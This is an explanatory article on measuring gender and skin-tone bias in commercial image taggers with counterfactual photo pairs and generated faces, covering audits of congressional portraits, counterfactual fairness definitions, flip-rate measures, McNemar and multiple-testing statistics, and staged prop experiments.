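# Testing image taggers for bias with restaged photographs and generated faces

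## What image taggers do and why researchers alter the picture

An image tagger is a computer system that describes what stands out in a picture using words called tags. A photograph of people on a tropical beach might be tagged "person", "sand", "palm tree" and "outdoors". Google, Amazon and Microsoft have sold taggers as online services since about 2016. Most people encounter the results without noticing, when they search their own photographs for "dog" or when a screen reader describes a picture to a blind user. The tags can vary with the gender or skin colour of the person in the picture. One way researchers test for this is to alter the person's apparent gender or skin tone, keep everything else the same, and see whether the tags change.

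*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines image tagging as applying tags that describe the salient aspects of an image's contents. In object recognition, a related task, the system tries to identify every object in view. A tagger instead returns what is worth mentioning, which may include an action, a facial expression or a social group as well as an object. A partly self-driving car uses object recognition to avoid obstacles, and nobody reads the output. People usually do read tags, as search results or as alt text (the written description that stands in for an image on a web page). The tags therefore give readers a sense of what, and who, deserves mention.

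Each tag comes with a confidence score, a number for how strongly the tag applies. Amazon's tagger is called Rekognition. *DetectLabels*, a reference page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, gives the example of a coastal picture that scores 98.5 for "lighthouse", 79.2 for "rock" and 75.1 for "sea". Rekognition leaves out tags that score under 55 unless the customer changes the threshold. A missing tag can therefore mean that the system found no trace of the thing or that it gave it a score of 54.

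### The congressional portraits

Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, examined whether taggers describe women and men differently when the pictures are much alike. They used the official portraits of the members of the 115th US Congress, which first met in January 2017. These portraits are unusually uniform for real photographs. Each shows one person in business clothes looking at the camera, usually against a plain background, and everyone in the set has the same job.

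The researchers sent the portraits to Google's image tagger, Cloud Vision, and sorted the returned tags into categories by hand. After adjusting for the member's race, age and party, they estimated that portraits of women received 5.3 tags about physical traits and the body, compared with 1.8 for men. Portraits of men received an estimated 4.7 tags about occupations, compared with 3 for women. The tagger labeled Senator Steve Daines an "official", a "businessperson" and a "spokesperson", and Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard a "television presenter" with "black hair".

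Few of these tags were plainly false. The researchers also paid crowd workers to check Cloud Vision's more confident tags on 9,250 images that members of Congress had tweeted, and the workers mostly agreed with the tags. The bias lay in which accurate tags each group got. The clearest example is "hairstyle", which the tagger gave to more than half the women's portraits and almost none of the men's, although by the researchers' count women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. Their standard for an unbiased tagger is "conditional demographic parity", which means that among pictures with the same content, each group should get each tag equally often.

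Cloud Vision also missed women more often than men. Its separate person detector, which at the time distinguished men from women, found the woman in 75.5% of the women's portraits and the man in 85.8% of the men's. In the tweeted pictures, which are far messier, it found 25.8% of the women and 45.3% of the men that human checkers saw.

Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers gave similar results on the portraits. Amazon's tagger applied "attorney" and "executive" to men, and "teen", "girl" and "kid" to women, although nobody in the set was younger than 34. Microsoft's put "cake" and "kitchen" on portraits of women that contained neither.

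Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*. They tested Amazon's tagger and one from the company Clarifai on 400 face images, half of them of people with Down syndrome. In both halves, tags about looks went more often to women, and tags about education and skill more often to men. The pictures were less uniform than the portraits because the researchers had to gather them from web searches, stock-photo sites and an existing collection of faces.

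### What existing photographs leave open

Both studies are observational audits, in which the researchers compared tags across groups in existing photographs without altering them. They found a group gap, meaning a difference between social groups in how often a tag is applied or how often it is right. This kind of audit can establish that a gap exists, but it is much less able to identify which feature of the pictures produced it.

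Schwemmer and colleagues deliberately kept hair, clothing and jewellery in their pictures, because people recognise gender partly by these in ordinary life. But no congressman in the set had long hair, and no congresswoman wore a necktie. Cloud Vision may have attached the label "hairstyle" to any head with hair below the ears, or it may have responded to lipstick, an open neckline or the shape of the jaw. Each of these would produce much the same numbers. Adjusting for age, race and party doesn't separate these explanations, since those are facts about the member and the tagger had only the picture. Adjusting for hair length wouldn't help either, because the set has no long-haired men to compare with the long-haired women.

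Cloud Vision gave the tag "smile" to more than 90% of the congresswomen and fewer than 25% of the congressmen. One of the researchers checked the portraits by eye and counted smiles on 91% of the women and 86% of the men. Schwemmer and colleagues think this suggests substantial bias, but they advise against relying on tags like this one, because people disagree about what counts as a smile, and gender affects both how people smile and whether onlookers see a smile. If the women in the portraits smiled more broadly, that could explain some of the gap. Ruling this out would require comparing the same smile on a woman's face and a man's.

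Researchers who use image tags as data need to know that the tags are skewed, but not why. For example, about 5% of the images that congresswomen tweeted got the tag "girl", against 1.5% for congressmen. This does not establish that congresswomen post more pictures of girls, because Cloud Vision also applied the tag to adult women in the portraits, and members of both sexes may simply have been posting pictures of themselves. The cause of the skew matters to anyone who wants to repair the tagger or claim that it gave a woman different tags because she looked like a woman.

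In an experiment, the tester first picks a sensitive attribute, which is a feature of the person pictured, such as perceived gender or skin tone, that the tester believes should not affect the tags in question. The tester then produces a counterfactual pair, two images meant to differ only in that attribute. Any difference in the tags can be attributed to the attribute, but only if the images differ in nothing else.

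### Five families of measurement

Altering pictures is one of several ways researchers have tried to measure the fairness of taggers. Katzman and colleagues surveyed these methods and sorted them into five groups.

1. Incidence-based: the researcher lists tags, images or pairings of the two that should never occur, and checks whether they do. The best-known bad pairing is the tag "gorillas", which Google Photos applied to a picture of Black people.
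2. Distribution-based: the researcher compares how often each tag goes to pictures of different groups, even where every tag is correct. Schwemmer and colleagues' counts of body and occupation tags belong here.
3. Performance-based: the researcher compares how often the tagger is right for different groups, as with the rates at which Cloud Vision detected women and men.
4. Perturbation-based: the researcher varies some aspect of a picture and watches whether the tags change.
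5. Internals-based: the researcher examines the model itself, for instance with a saliency map, which highlights the regions of a picture that weighed most in producing a tag.

The last family usually requires access to the model's inner workings, which the companies selling taggers do not disclose. Perturbation requires only submitting pictures and reading the tags that come back, so it is one of the few ways an outsider can investigate causes in a commercial system.

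Altering pictures to test a tagger rests on two premises, according to Katzman and colleagues. The first is that a tagger should not reproduce spurious correlations from its training data. In an extreme example from Schwemmer and colleagues, a system trained on pictures in which every man wears a suit and no woman does may learn not to apply the tag "suit" to a woman who is plainly wearing one. The second premise is that certain aspects of a picture should not affect certain tags. For example, the look of someone's face should not affect which occupation the tagger assigns.

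This second premise is a value judgement that test images can't supply, so the tester has to decide which attributes should be irrelevant to which tags. For example, putting a long wig on a man should add the tag "long hair" but should not change "doctor" to "nurse".

Some perturbation tests serve only to diagnose why a tagger performs worse on one group. If the difference shrinks once the researcher removes pictures in which something partly covers the face, the covering is the likely cause, which Katzman and colleagues consider less worrying than the alternatives. In the stricter invariance test, the researcher varies something that should not affect the tags, and any change in them counts against the system.

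Katzman and colleagues mention three ways researchers have obtained the images. They have rephotographed people with props such as wigs. They have generated faces with a GAN (generative adversarial network), an image generator trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its images from real ones. They have also paired existing pictures with matching content, such as similarly composed photographs of a male and a female chief executive.

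Some of these methods are more experimental than others. A wig changes only the hair, which gives the researcher good control over a narrow feature. A GAN can change the whole face but may change other things too. With matched pairs, the researcher alters nothing. Two chief executives are different people with different expressions and jackets, and the researcher trusts that the match is close enough. Katzman and colleagues list a comparison of tags on standardized headshots of politicians of different genders as one example of a perturbation test, but they classify the congressional portraits, which nearly fit that description, under distribution. The line between audit and experiment therefore falls within this family of methods, and matched portraits raise much of the same problem as "hairstyle".

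### The harm in a tag

A changed tag may be serious or trivial, and Katzman and colleagues offer terms for judging which. They distinguish allocational harms, where people unfairly lose access to something like a job or a loan, from representational harms, which affect how people think about a social group and so its standing in society. Taggers are seldom used to decide who gets a job or a loan, so the concern is mostly with representational harms, and the researchers describe four kinds.

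Reifying a group means treating it as a fixed, natural category that anyone can tell from a person's appearance. A system that sorts everyone into "man" or "woman" does this, and a tester can expose it by varying a person's appearance until the gender tag changes. Stereotyping means reproducing over-general beliefs about a group, as when taggers put "nurse" on pictures of female doctors. Even accurate tags can stereotype, for example when a tagger describes men by their professions and women by their looks.

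Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect. The tag "gorillas" is a flagrant example. A milder one is the tag "costume" on a picture of a religious group's wedding clothes. The matching perturbation test is to add a cheongsam, a Chinese dress, to a picture and see whether "costume" appears. Erasing a group means failing to recognise its members or the things bound up with their identity. A tagger does this when it omits "person" because the person wears a hijab, or drops "person" after the tester edits an assistive device into the picture.

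Any of the five families can measure any of the four harms, so readers can't tell from the method alone which harm the researcher had in mind. Katzman and colleagues ask researchers to name the harm. This seems especially reasonable for invariance tests, where losing "person" and gaining "smile" each count as one changed tag.

They also warn that a remedy for one harm can aggravate another. Deleting every tag that names a social group is the obvious way to stop a tagger from reifying those groups, but a picture of suffragists marching would then be tagged "people", "walking" and "street", which misses the point of the picture. A social media platform may accept that loss, but the developers of a tagger for blind users might well not.

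### Google's removal of gender tags

Google made this trade in 2020, when Cloud Vision stopped returning tags such as "man" and "woman" after 19 February and began returning "person" instead, according to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*. Google explained there that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and cited its principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, later one of Katzman's co-authors, welcomed the decision in an interview with VentureBeat. Scheuerman had led a study the previous autumn in which services from Amazon, Clarifai, Microsoft and others were more than 95% accurate on the gender of cisgender people but misclassified trans men as women 38% of the time.

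Removing gender labels addresses reifying, but it does little about the congressional portraits, because their most telling tags, "hairstyle" and "television presenter", never mentioned gender. Schwemmer and colleagues collected their data before the removal. Google then replaced the tagging model in December 2020 and announced another in August 2024. The study's percentages therefore describe an earlier version of Cloud Vision, and the current one may distribute those tags differently.

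As of August 2026, Google's notes record no return of the gender tags, so anyone testing Cloud Vision has to check whether gender influences the remaining tags. Google's competitors did not follow it in removing such tags. Microsoft still uses "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" in its automatic captions by default, though developers can switch to "person". Its alt text guidance, *Generate image alt text with Image Analysis*, acknowledges that captions in rare cases call an adult woman a "girl". Microsoft will shut down the whole service, including the tagger, on 25 September 2028 and is directing customers to general-purpose GPT models, among other replacements.

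Amazon's tagger appears to have kept its gendered vocabulary. *AWS Rekognition DetectLabels*, documentation from late 2025 by the software vendor PixelBin, includes a sample response that tags a portrait "girl" and "teen" with 98% confidence. Both tags fall under the broader tag "person", and "girl" also falls under "female". The sample may be older than the documentation. Rekognition's separate face-analysis function still predicts whether a face is male or female, and AWS cautions developers that it bases this prediction only on appearance. AWS gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, who might be predicted to be female.

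## Measuring whether tags change

Before measuring anything, the tester has to decide which tags the altered attribute should be allowed to affect. Putting a long wig on a man should add "long hair" and not affect "doctor". "Hairstyle" is a harder case because the wig arguably makes the hair more worth mentioning, but this tag also produced one of the most lopsided results in the congressional portraits.

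Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ran into the same difficulty with software that scores online comments for toxicity. They swapped the words for social groups and compared the scores. An ordinary classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%, though the scores should match. But "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so those scores should differ. The researchers call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that demanding equal scores on them can hurt the more vulnerable group. They had no formula for spotting these pairs, so they concentrated on comments that human raters had judged harmless, where asymmetric pairs seemed less likely.

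For each sensitive attribute, the tester can go through the tagger's vocabulary and list the tags that must not change when that attribute changes. If the pictures differ in skin tone, the list includes "smile", "doctor" and "person". If they differ in perceived gender, a tester who accepts gender tags would leave out "woman". It is best to write the list before seeing any results, because almost any change is easy to excuse afterwards.

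### Two definitions of "no change"

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Write A for the protected attribute (such as race), X for everything else the system can observe about the person, and Ŷ for the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every possible output y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute,

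P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

The arrow means "set the attribute to this value". Both sides concern the same person, whose actual attribute is a and whose other observed features are x. The left side is the probability of output y with the person's actual attribute, and the right side is the probability had the attribute been a′. Both sides are probabilities because some relevant facts about the person are hidden.

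To work out the right side, the tester needs a causal model: a diagram of what causes what, and an equation for each effect. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example about a tax authority that predicts fraud from income. In the example's model, income on a scale from 0 to 1 equals 0.5, plus 0.2 for locals, plus a personal component. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his personal component must be 0.2. If he were an immigrant, he would keep his personal component but lose the 0.2 for locals, so his income would be 0.7. The tester then checks whether the system makes the same prediction for Bob as an immigrant with an income of 0.7 as it does for Bob as a local with an income of 0.9.

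The tester changes the attribute and also whatever the attribute causes. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to buy them. In the example, members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The tester imagines a driver of a different race by holding aggressiveness fixed and letting the colour of the car change. If the premium changes too, the pricing is unfair, even though the insurer did not use race.

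People seldom know the right causal diagram, and Valério and colleagues note that even ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible diagrams. With portraits, the choice of diagram affects what the altered picture should look like. If gender causes hair length, the male counterpart of a long-haired woman may have short hair, but if the two are only correlated, he should keep her long hair. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats gender and hair length as only correlated. It changes beards and hairlines along with a person's sex but leaves hair length alone.

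Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a broader question. They wanted to formalise the informal tests in which someone pokes a model and watches what happens, such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checking that the predicted sentiment stays put. Let Z be anything that the analyst thinks should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

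f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

except perhaps in cases that have probability zero.

The two definitions differ in scope, since Z can be a cuisine or the colour of a wall, whereas Kusner and colleagues had attributes like race and sex in mind. Veitch and colleagues also require the two outputs to be equal, while Kusner and colleagues require only equal probabilities. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) give an example that meets the second requirement but not the first. It amounts to two coin tosses, one for the attribute and one for a hidden trait, with an output of 1 only when the coins differ. Changing the attribute flips every person's output, but half of all people get a 1 whichever value the attribute takes, so the probabilities are equal.

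For most image taggers, this gap disappears. Kusner and colleagues compare probabilities for a person whose observed features are known, and for a tagger those features are the picture. If the tagger always returns the same tags for the same picture, the original's tags are certain, so the probabilities match only if the altered picture gets the same tags. Fawkes and Evans prove that the definitions are equivalent for any predictor that is a fixed function of what it observes. Veitch and colleagues also treat them as equivalent when Z is a protected attribute. If the tagger has some randomness, the tester would have to compare tag frequencies over repeated submissions.

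Under both definitions, a tagger fails if "doctor" disappears in even one pair. Garg and colleagues relax the requirement by letting the two scores differ by up to a chosen tolerance, ε, but every pair must still fall within it, so the result depends only on the pair with the largest difference. Researchers need averages to compare taggers or to measure how badly one fails.

### Scores, flips and cancellation

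Call the original picture x and the altered one x′, and let s(x) be the confidence score for some tag, from 0 to 1. The simplest measure is the signed score sensitivity:

mean of [s(x′) − s(x)] over all pairs.

*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) measures the average change in a classifier's score on faces made by a GAN. The original face is G(z), which the generator G makes from the latent code z. The altered face is G(z + d), where d is a step that adds a feature such as a beard. A result of −0.1 for "smile" would mean that adding the beard lowers the smile score by 0.1 on average.

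Suppose instead that the beard raises the score by 0.2 on half the faces and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. The signed sensitivity is then zero, although the beard affected every face. The absolute version avoids this by ignoring the direction of each change:

mean of |s(x′) − s(x)| over all pairs,

which here comes to 0.2. Denton and colleagues mention the absolute version only in a footnote, because they were looking for systematic bias, the kind that pushes scores one way. Garg and colleagues made it their main measure. I would not call either choice wrong, since a tester may care about a consistent push or about any dependence at all, but a signed average near zero should never be reported as if it showed invariance.

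Most of the time the tester sees only whether a tag appeared. Set a threshold c, and let y(x) be 1 if the score is at least c and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tester submits 200 counterfactual pairs, each with a feminine and a masculine version of the same portrait, and counts the tag "nurse":

| | "Nurse" on masculine version | No "nurse" on masculine version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" on feminine version | 30 | 14 | 44 |
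| No "nurse" on feminine version | 4 | 152 | 156 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The tag appears on 44 of the feminine versions (22%) and 34 of the masculine ones (17%). The signed average of y(x′) − y(x), which Denton and colleagues call classification sensitivity, is the difference between those rates, or 5 percentage points. The flip rate counts every pair in which the tag appears on one version only:

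mean of 1[y(x′) ≠ y(x)] = (14 + 4) / 200 = 9%,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Jung and colleagues call this quantity counterfactual disparity.

If the 18 flips had split evenly, nine each way, "nurse" would appear on 39 pictures of each kind and the signed average would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 9%. Denton and colleagues compute their signed measure by subtracting one kind of flip from the other, although they describe it as the likelihood of a flip in either direction. They acknowledge that it doesn't show the number of flips, and they plot the two directions separately.

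Directional flip rates have a trap of their own. Denton and colleagues, like Valério and colleagues, divide each kind of flip by the number of pictures that could have flipped that way. Taking the masculine version as the original, the rates are

- gained: 14 / 166 = 8.4%
- lost: 4 / 34 = 11.8%.

Making a face more feminine added the tag "nurse" 14 times and removed it 4 times, but a reader who saw only these percentages might conclude that it tends to remove the tag. If the feminine version is treated as the original, the same table gives a loss rate of 32% and a gain rate of 3%. Publishing the four counts avoids this confusion.

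The flip rate also depends on how common the tag is. The 152 pairs without "nurse" on either version count as agreement, and a tag that appears on 1% of the pictures of each kind cannot flip in more than 2% of pairs. Among the 48 pairs where "nurse" appeared at all, it flipped in 18, or 38%. Jung and colleagues edited photographs to change the visible signs of a person's sex, and an ordinary classifier's output for blond hair changed on 10.26% of the pairs. The output of another, trained to detect smiles, changed on 18.06%. But the researchers had selected equal numbers of originals with and without the feature, and the maximum possible flip rate would have been much lower for a rare tag.

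### What the tagger's output does to the measures

At Amazon's default threshold of 55, the tag "nurse" flips if it scores 54 on one picture and 56 on the other, but not if it scores 60 and 95. Flip rates therefore magnify small changes near the threshold and hide large ones that don't cross it. When Denton and colleagues looked only at faces with smile scores between 0.3 and 0.7, around their threshold of 0.5, the scores changed more than they did across all faces, and the classifications changed even more. A tester can get a higher flip rate from the same tagger by choosing more borderline pictures.

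Measures based on confidence scores would avoid this if the tester could see all the scores. The four commercial services that Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) tested in *Gender Slopes* gave scores only for the tags they returned, and the paper's illustrations show a 0 for each missing tag. If a tester includes these zeros in an average, a tag whose score drops from 56 to 54, just below the service's threshold, is counted as dropping to 0. Lowering the threshold as far as the service allows reduces the problem. Joo and Kärkkäinen fitted a slope to graded edits of each face, using only the presence or absence of tags. They found that confidence scores made little difference to the results.

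Some systems return only the k tags with the highest scores, called a top-k list. A tag can then disappear without its own score changing. Suppose "doctor" ranks last of ten tags on the first portrait, and the wig adds "long hair" with a higher score. "Doctor" then drops off the list. This raises the tagger's flip rate, although the only real change was the addition of "long hair", which the tester had approved. Requesting a longer list usually solves this.

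Testers can also compare the whole sets of tags. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of tags that both pictures share divided by the number that appear on either. If one picture gets "person", "smile", "coat" and "doctor" and the other gets "person", "smile", "coat" and "nurse", they share three tags out of five, for an index of 0.6. Replacing "coat" with "jacket" instead would give exactly the same number, so the index is a poor guide to harm. It also counts permitted changes unless the tester first removes them, and a threshold or a cap on the list can alter it in the ways just described. (Free-text descriptions need other methods, since two sentences can mean the same thing in different words.)

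A service may also return slightly different tags when someone submits the same file twice. This random variation tends to average out of the signed measures, although it makes them less precise. It inflates the absolute measure and the flip rate, because a change in either direction adds to the total. Suppose 36 of the 200 portraits are so borderline that "nurse" appears on them in half of all submissions, at random. Two submissions of the same borderline portrait would disagree half the time, so submitting all 200 portraits twice without altering them would produce about 18 flips, a flip rate of 9%. Random variation also lowers the Jaccard index of identical pictures.

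One safeguard is to submit every original twice and report how often its tags change between submissions, alongside the main flip rate. Testers can also check how the tagger handles irrelevant differences. Denton and colleagues took generated faces that their classifier had labelled as smiling and made new faces from latent codes between those of the original faces. The classifier also labelled 98% of the new faces as smiling, which suggests its answers were not simply erratic.

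### Testing the "nurse" result

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no data, can be used to check whether the 14–4 split could be due to chance. The tester ignores the 182 pairs on which the two versions agree and uses only the 18 flips. If the alteration is as likely to add the "nurse" tag as to remove it, each flip is like a fair coin toss. The chance of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 4,048 / 262,144, or about 0.015. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided split the other way gives the exact test's p-value of about 0.03.

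Treating the feminine and masculine pictures as two unrelated groups of 200 would discard most of this information. An unpaired comparison of 22% with 17% gives a p-value of about 0.21, which few people would take as evidence of a difference. Pairing helps because each portrait serves as its own control.

The exact test is rather conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often different versions of the test raise a false alarm at the 5% level, across 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. The exact version did so only 2% of the time on average. They prefer the mid-p version, whose false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. For "nurse", that gives 0.031 − 0.012 = 0.019.

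McNemar's test can provide evidence that a tag changes more often in one direction than the other, even when there is noise that is equally likely to add or remove the tag. But it can't establish invariance. If "nurse" is added on nine pairs and removed on nine others, the p-value is 1, even though the tag changed on 18 pairs. If the tagger always gives the same answer to the same picture, a single flip refutes invariance without any test. McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Two hundred pairs made from ten edits of each of 20 faces contain much less information than 200 independent pairs would.

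### Five hundred tags at once

Most testers check more than one tag. If a tester checks 500 tags that the alteration doesn't affect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 500 × 0.05 = 25 of them as significant on average. The exact McNemar test would flag fewer, perhaps ten based on the average false-alarm rate reported by Fagerland and colleagues, and fewer still if the tags are rare. A tag that flips only five times can't reach significance, because even if all five flips go the same way, the p-value is 0.0625.

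The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which *MultipleTesting.com* (Menyhart, Weltz and Győrffy, 2021) explains along with several alternatives. The tester divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the 500 tags needs a p-value below 0.0001. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. "Nurse" falls far short, since with 18 flips only an 18–0 split would pass.

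That is a strict standard for a tester who is exploring and can tolerate a few false leads. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tags. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k / 500, so the thresholds are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and so on. The tester then finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and flags that tag and every tag before it. If the three smallest p-values were 0.00001, 0.00008 and 0.00012, all three tags would pass, although the third would fail the Bonferroni test. "Nurse", at 0.031, would pass only if at least 309 of the 500 tags had p-values that low.

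Tags are not independent. "Nurse", "hospital" and "stethoscope" tend to appear together, while "nurse" may appear in place of "doctor". According to the review *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid when the p-values are positively correlated, and a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers more general kinds of dependence. For 500 tags, the stricter version divides every threshold by about 6.8.

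Counts of rare tags cause the opposite problem. *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (Heller and Gur, 2011) notes that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can be highly conservative with discrete data such as these, and develops more powerful alternatives. A simpler step is to drop every tag with fewer than six flips before checking which way they went. Those tags cannot reach the 5% level, and removing them leaves fewer tests to correct for.

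Joo and Kärkkäinen took a blunter approach and listed only tags with p-values below 0.001 and slopes above a minimum size. With that p-value cutoff, 500 unaffected tags would produce 0.5 false alarms on average. The minimum slope is also sensible, because with enough pairs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

A tester who had chosen "nurse" in advance as the one tag of interest could accept the p-value of 0.03 as it stands, but one who found it by searching through 500 tags could treat it as a lead and retest only the tags that stood out, using 200 new pairs. Only one or two of 25 false alarms from the first round should show up again in the second.

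## Staged photographs of real people

A flip rate is only as trustworthy as the pairs of pictures used to measure it, and the most direct way to make a pair is to photograph real people. The tester can photograph the same person with and without a wig, make-up or some other prop, or photograph different people in the same clothes, pose and light and compare the tags by group. Because both designs use real faces, flaws left by a face generator or an editing program can't affect the tags. But people move between shots, and no two people look alike, so the pictures in a pair always differ in more than the chosen feature.

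### One person, photographed again

An early example is Kerry Rodden's 2017 essay *Is that a boy or a girl? Exploring a neural network's construction of gender*, which Denton and colleagues name as the work closest to their own GAN experiment. By their account, Rodden examined how the output of a gender classifier (software that labels a face male or female) changes when the same person has, for example, a different hair length or facial expression. The images were real photographs chosen by hand, which makes the demonstration vivid but also makes it easy to select photographs that support the point.

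A better-known demonstration happened by accident. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at MIT, was building a mirror that laid images such as a lion's face over the viewer's reflection. According to her account in Google Arts & Culture's *Joy Buolamwini*, the face-tracking software kept losing her face until, as a last resort, she put on a white Halloween mask. This is good evidence that the software failed on her face, but weaker evidence about why, because a mask changes the shape and texture of a face as well as its colour. A dark mask of the same make would have helped to separate these effects.

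The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) includes a prop test with this sort of extra condition. The journalists investigated software that scores pictures for "raciness", or how sexually suggestive they are. One of them, Gianluca Mauro, posed for the pictures. Microsoft's system scored him below 22% when he was bare-chested and in long trousers. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, although it covered more of him, and was 99% when the bra was held beside him instead.

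Taking the bra off in the third picture did not lower the score, so the software seems to have been reacting to the bra as an object rather than to a bra on a body. The garments may also partly explain another of the newspaper's comparisons, in which a photograph of two women in underwear scored 96% and one of two men in underwear scored 14%. A classifier that rates bras as racy will still penalise women far more often than men, but it would need a different remedy from one that reacts to women's faces.

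Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told The Guardian that the company's initial results did not suggest that such false positives were disproportionately common for women. Mauro's pictures aren't enough to determine whether they were, since they show only one man and each arrangement has only one published score.

A tester who uses photographs of only one person may infer a rule that does not hold for others. Pew Research Center's *How does a computer ‘see’ gender?* (Baronavski and Bell, 2020) is an interactive web page that uses photographs of the centre's own staff and invites readers to work out which parts of a face matter most to a gender classifier. Baronavski and Bell say the exercise demonstrates how hard it is to find any consistent pattern.

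### Drag vs AI

The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has turned prop tests into a workshop. According to the organisation's *#DRAGVSAI*, participants first learn how facial recognition works. Drag performers then help them use make-up, accessories and found objects to confuse software said to read age, gender or identity. The organisation supplies a facilitation guide, slides, videos and a testing tool named Serving Face so that others can run the workshop.

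The first one took place at Boston Public Library in November 2019, with thirteen teenagers and one school instructor. According to American Libraries' *Dragging AI* (2020), the organisers split the technology into "chambers", one for each task. In the Ghost Chamber, the participants tried to stop the software from detecting a face. In the Drag and Infinity Chambers, they tried to defeat its guesses about gender and age, and in the Dodge Chamber, they tried to lower its confidence that it had matched a face to a person. Buolamwini's team built a browser-based tool for the workshop because the organisers couldn't be sure the existing app they had tested would keep the teenagers' photographs out of a database.

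*Taking Play and Tinkering Seriously in AI Education* (Ruppert, 2024) focuses on what people learn in the workshops rather than how often the software errs. Ruppert examines how participants make sense of the technical and political sides of AI while they experiment on their own faces, and argues that play and tinkering can help them think critically about AI.

Rodden's essay and the Drag vs AI workshops are demonstrations and teaching exercises with few subjects, and nobody should cite them as measurements of bias. The workshops would be hard to turn into measurements even with more people, because a participant in drag changes eyebrows, cheekbones, lips and hair all at once, so a changed label can't be traced to any one of them. Participants also keep adjusting a look until it defeats the software. This shows that at least one look works, which is useful to a person who wants to avoid surveillance,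 but an estimate of the average effect of make-up would have to include the failed attempts.

### Turning the demonstration into an experiment

A tester could get proper measurements from the same props with a few precautions. First, the camera should stand on a tripod at a set distance from the chair, with lamps instead of a window for light, and with exposure, focus and colour balance set by hand. Automatic exposure is especially risky because a black wig darkens the scene, so the camera brightens the whole picture and the sitter's skin comes out lighter. The tester would then have changed the apparent skin tone while meaning to change only the hair.

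The second precaution is to take repeat shots with nothing changed. Submitting one file twice reveals whether the service itself is erratic, but not how much the tags vary when the sitter blinks or tilts their head. For that, the tester needs several photographs of the sitter without the wig and several with it. Suppose one sitter poses ten times each way, with these results:

| Tag | Shots with the tag, no wig | Shots with the tag, long wig | Disagreement between two no-wig shots | Disagreement between two wig shots | Disagreement between a no-wig shot and a wig shot |
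|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Smile" | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 47% | 56% | 50% |
| "Hairstyle" | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 20% | 20% | 82% |

The last column is the flip rate the tester would report after comparing every no-wig shot with every wig shot. The "smile" tag differs in half of those pairs, but it differs just as often between two shots of the same kind. The "hairstyle" tag differs in 20% of same-kind pairs because the sitter moves between shots, and the wig raises that rate to 82%. With only one photograph of each kind, the tester could have seen either tag flip and could not have told whether the wig was the cause.

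The order of the shots also matters. If all the plain photographs come first, the sitter may be stiff in those and relaxed or bored in the ones with the wig. Alternating between the two kinds spreads this change across both. The tester should submit every usable shot, because choosing the "best" picture of each kind lets the tester's expectations influence the results.

Third, each prop needs a test in both directions. A long wig on a short-haired sitter adds length, but it also adds a wig, with its odd sheen and hairline. So the tester should put a short wig on a long-haired sitter as well. If the tagger responds to length, "hairstyle" should become more common in the first case and less common in the second. If "costume" becomes more common in both, the tagger is probably responding to the wig's artificial look. A wig that closely resembles the sitter's own hair is a useful further check,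 much like a placebo pill in a drug trial. (Whether a convincing wig changes the sitter's apparent gender or only their hair is a separate problem.)

The same logic applies to things people can take off, such as a necktie. A tester can photograph women and men with and without one. If the tagger applies "businessperson" to everyone when they wear the tie and to no one when they don't, clothing may explain much of the difference seen in the congressional portraits, where only men wore ties.

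Finally, the tester needs several sitters and must use the number of sitters, not photographs, as the sample size, because even a thousand pictures of Mauro are evidence only about Mauro. One simple analysis works out, for each sitter, whether the tag appeared on a larger share of shots with the prop or without it, and then tests whether more sitters' results go in one direction than chance would explain. As with flips, five sitters are too few to reach the usual 5% level, and six are enough only if all their results go in the same direction (p = 0.03). With twenty sitters, fifteen in one direction are enough (p = 0.04). The sitters should also vary in age, skin tone and gender, in case the prop affects the tag for some people and not others.

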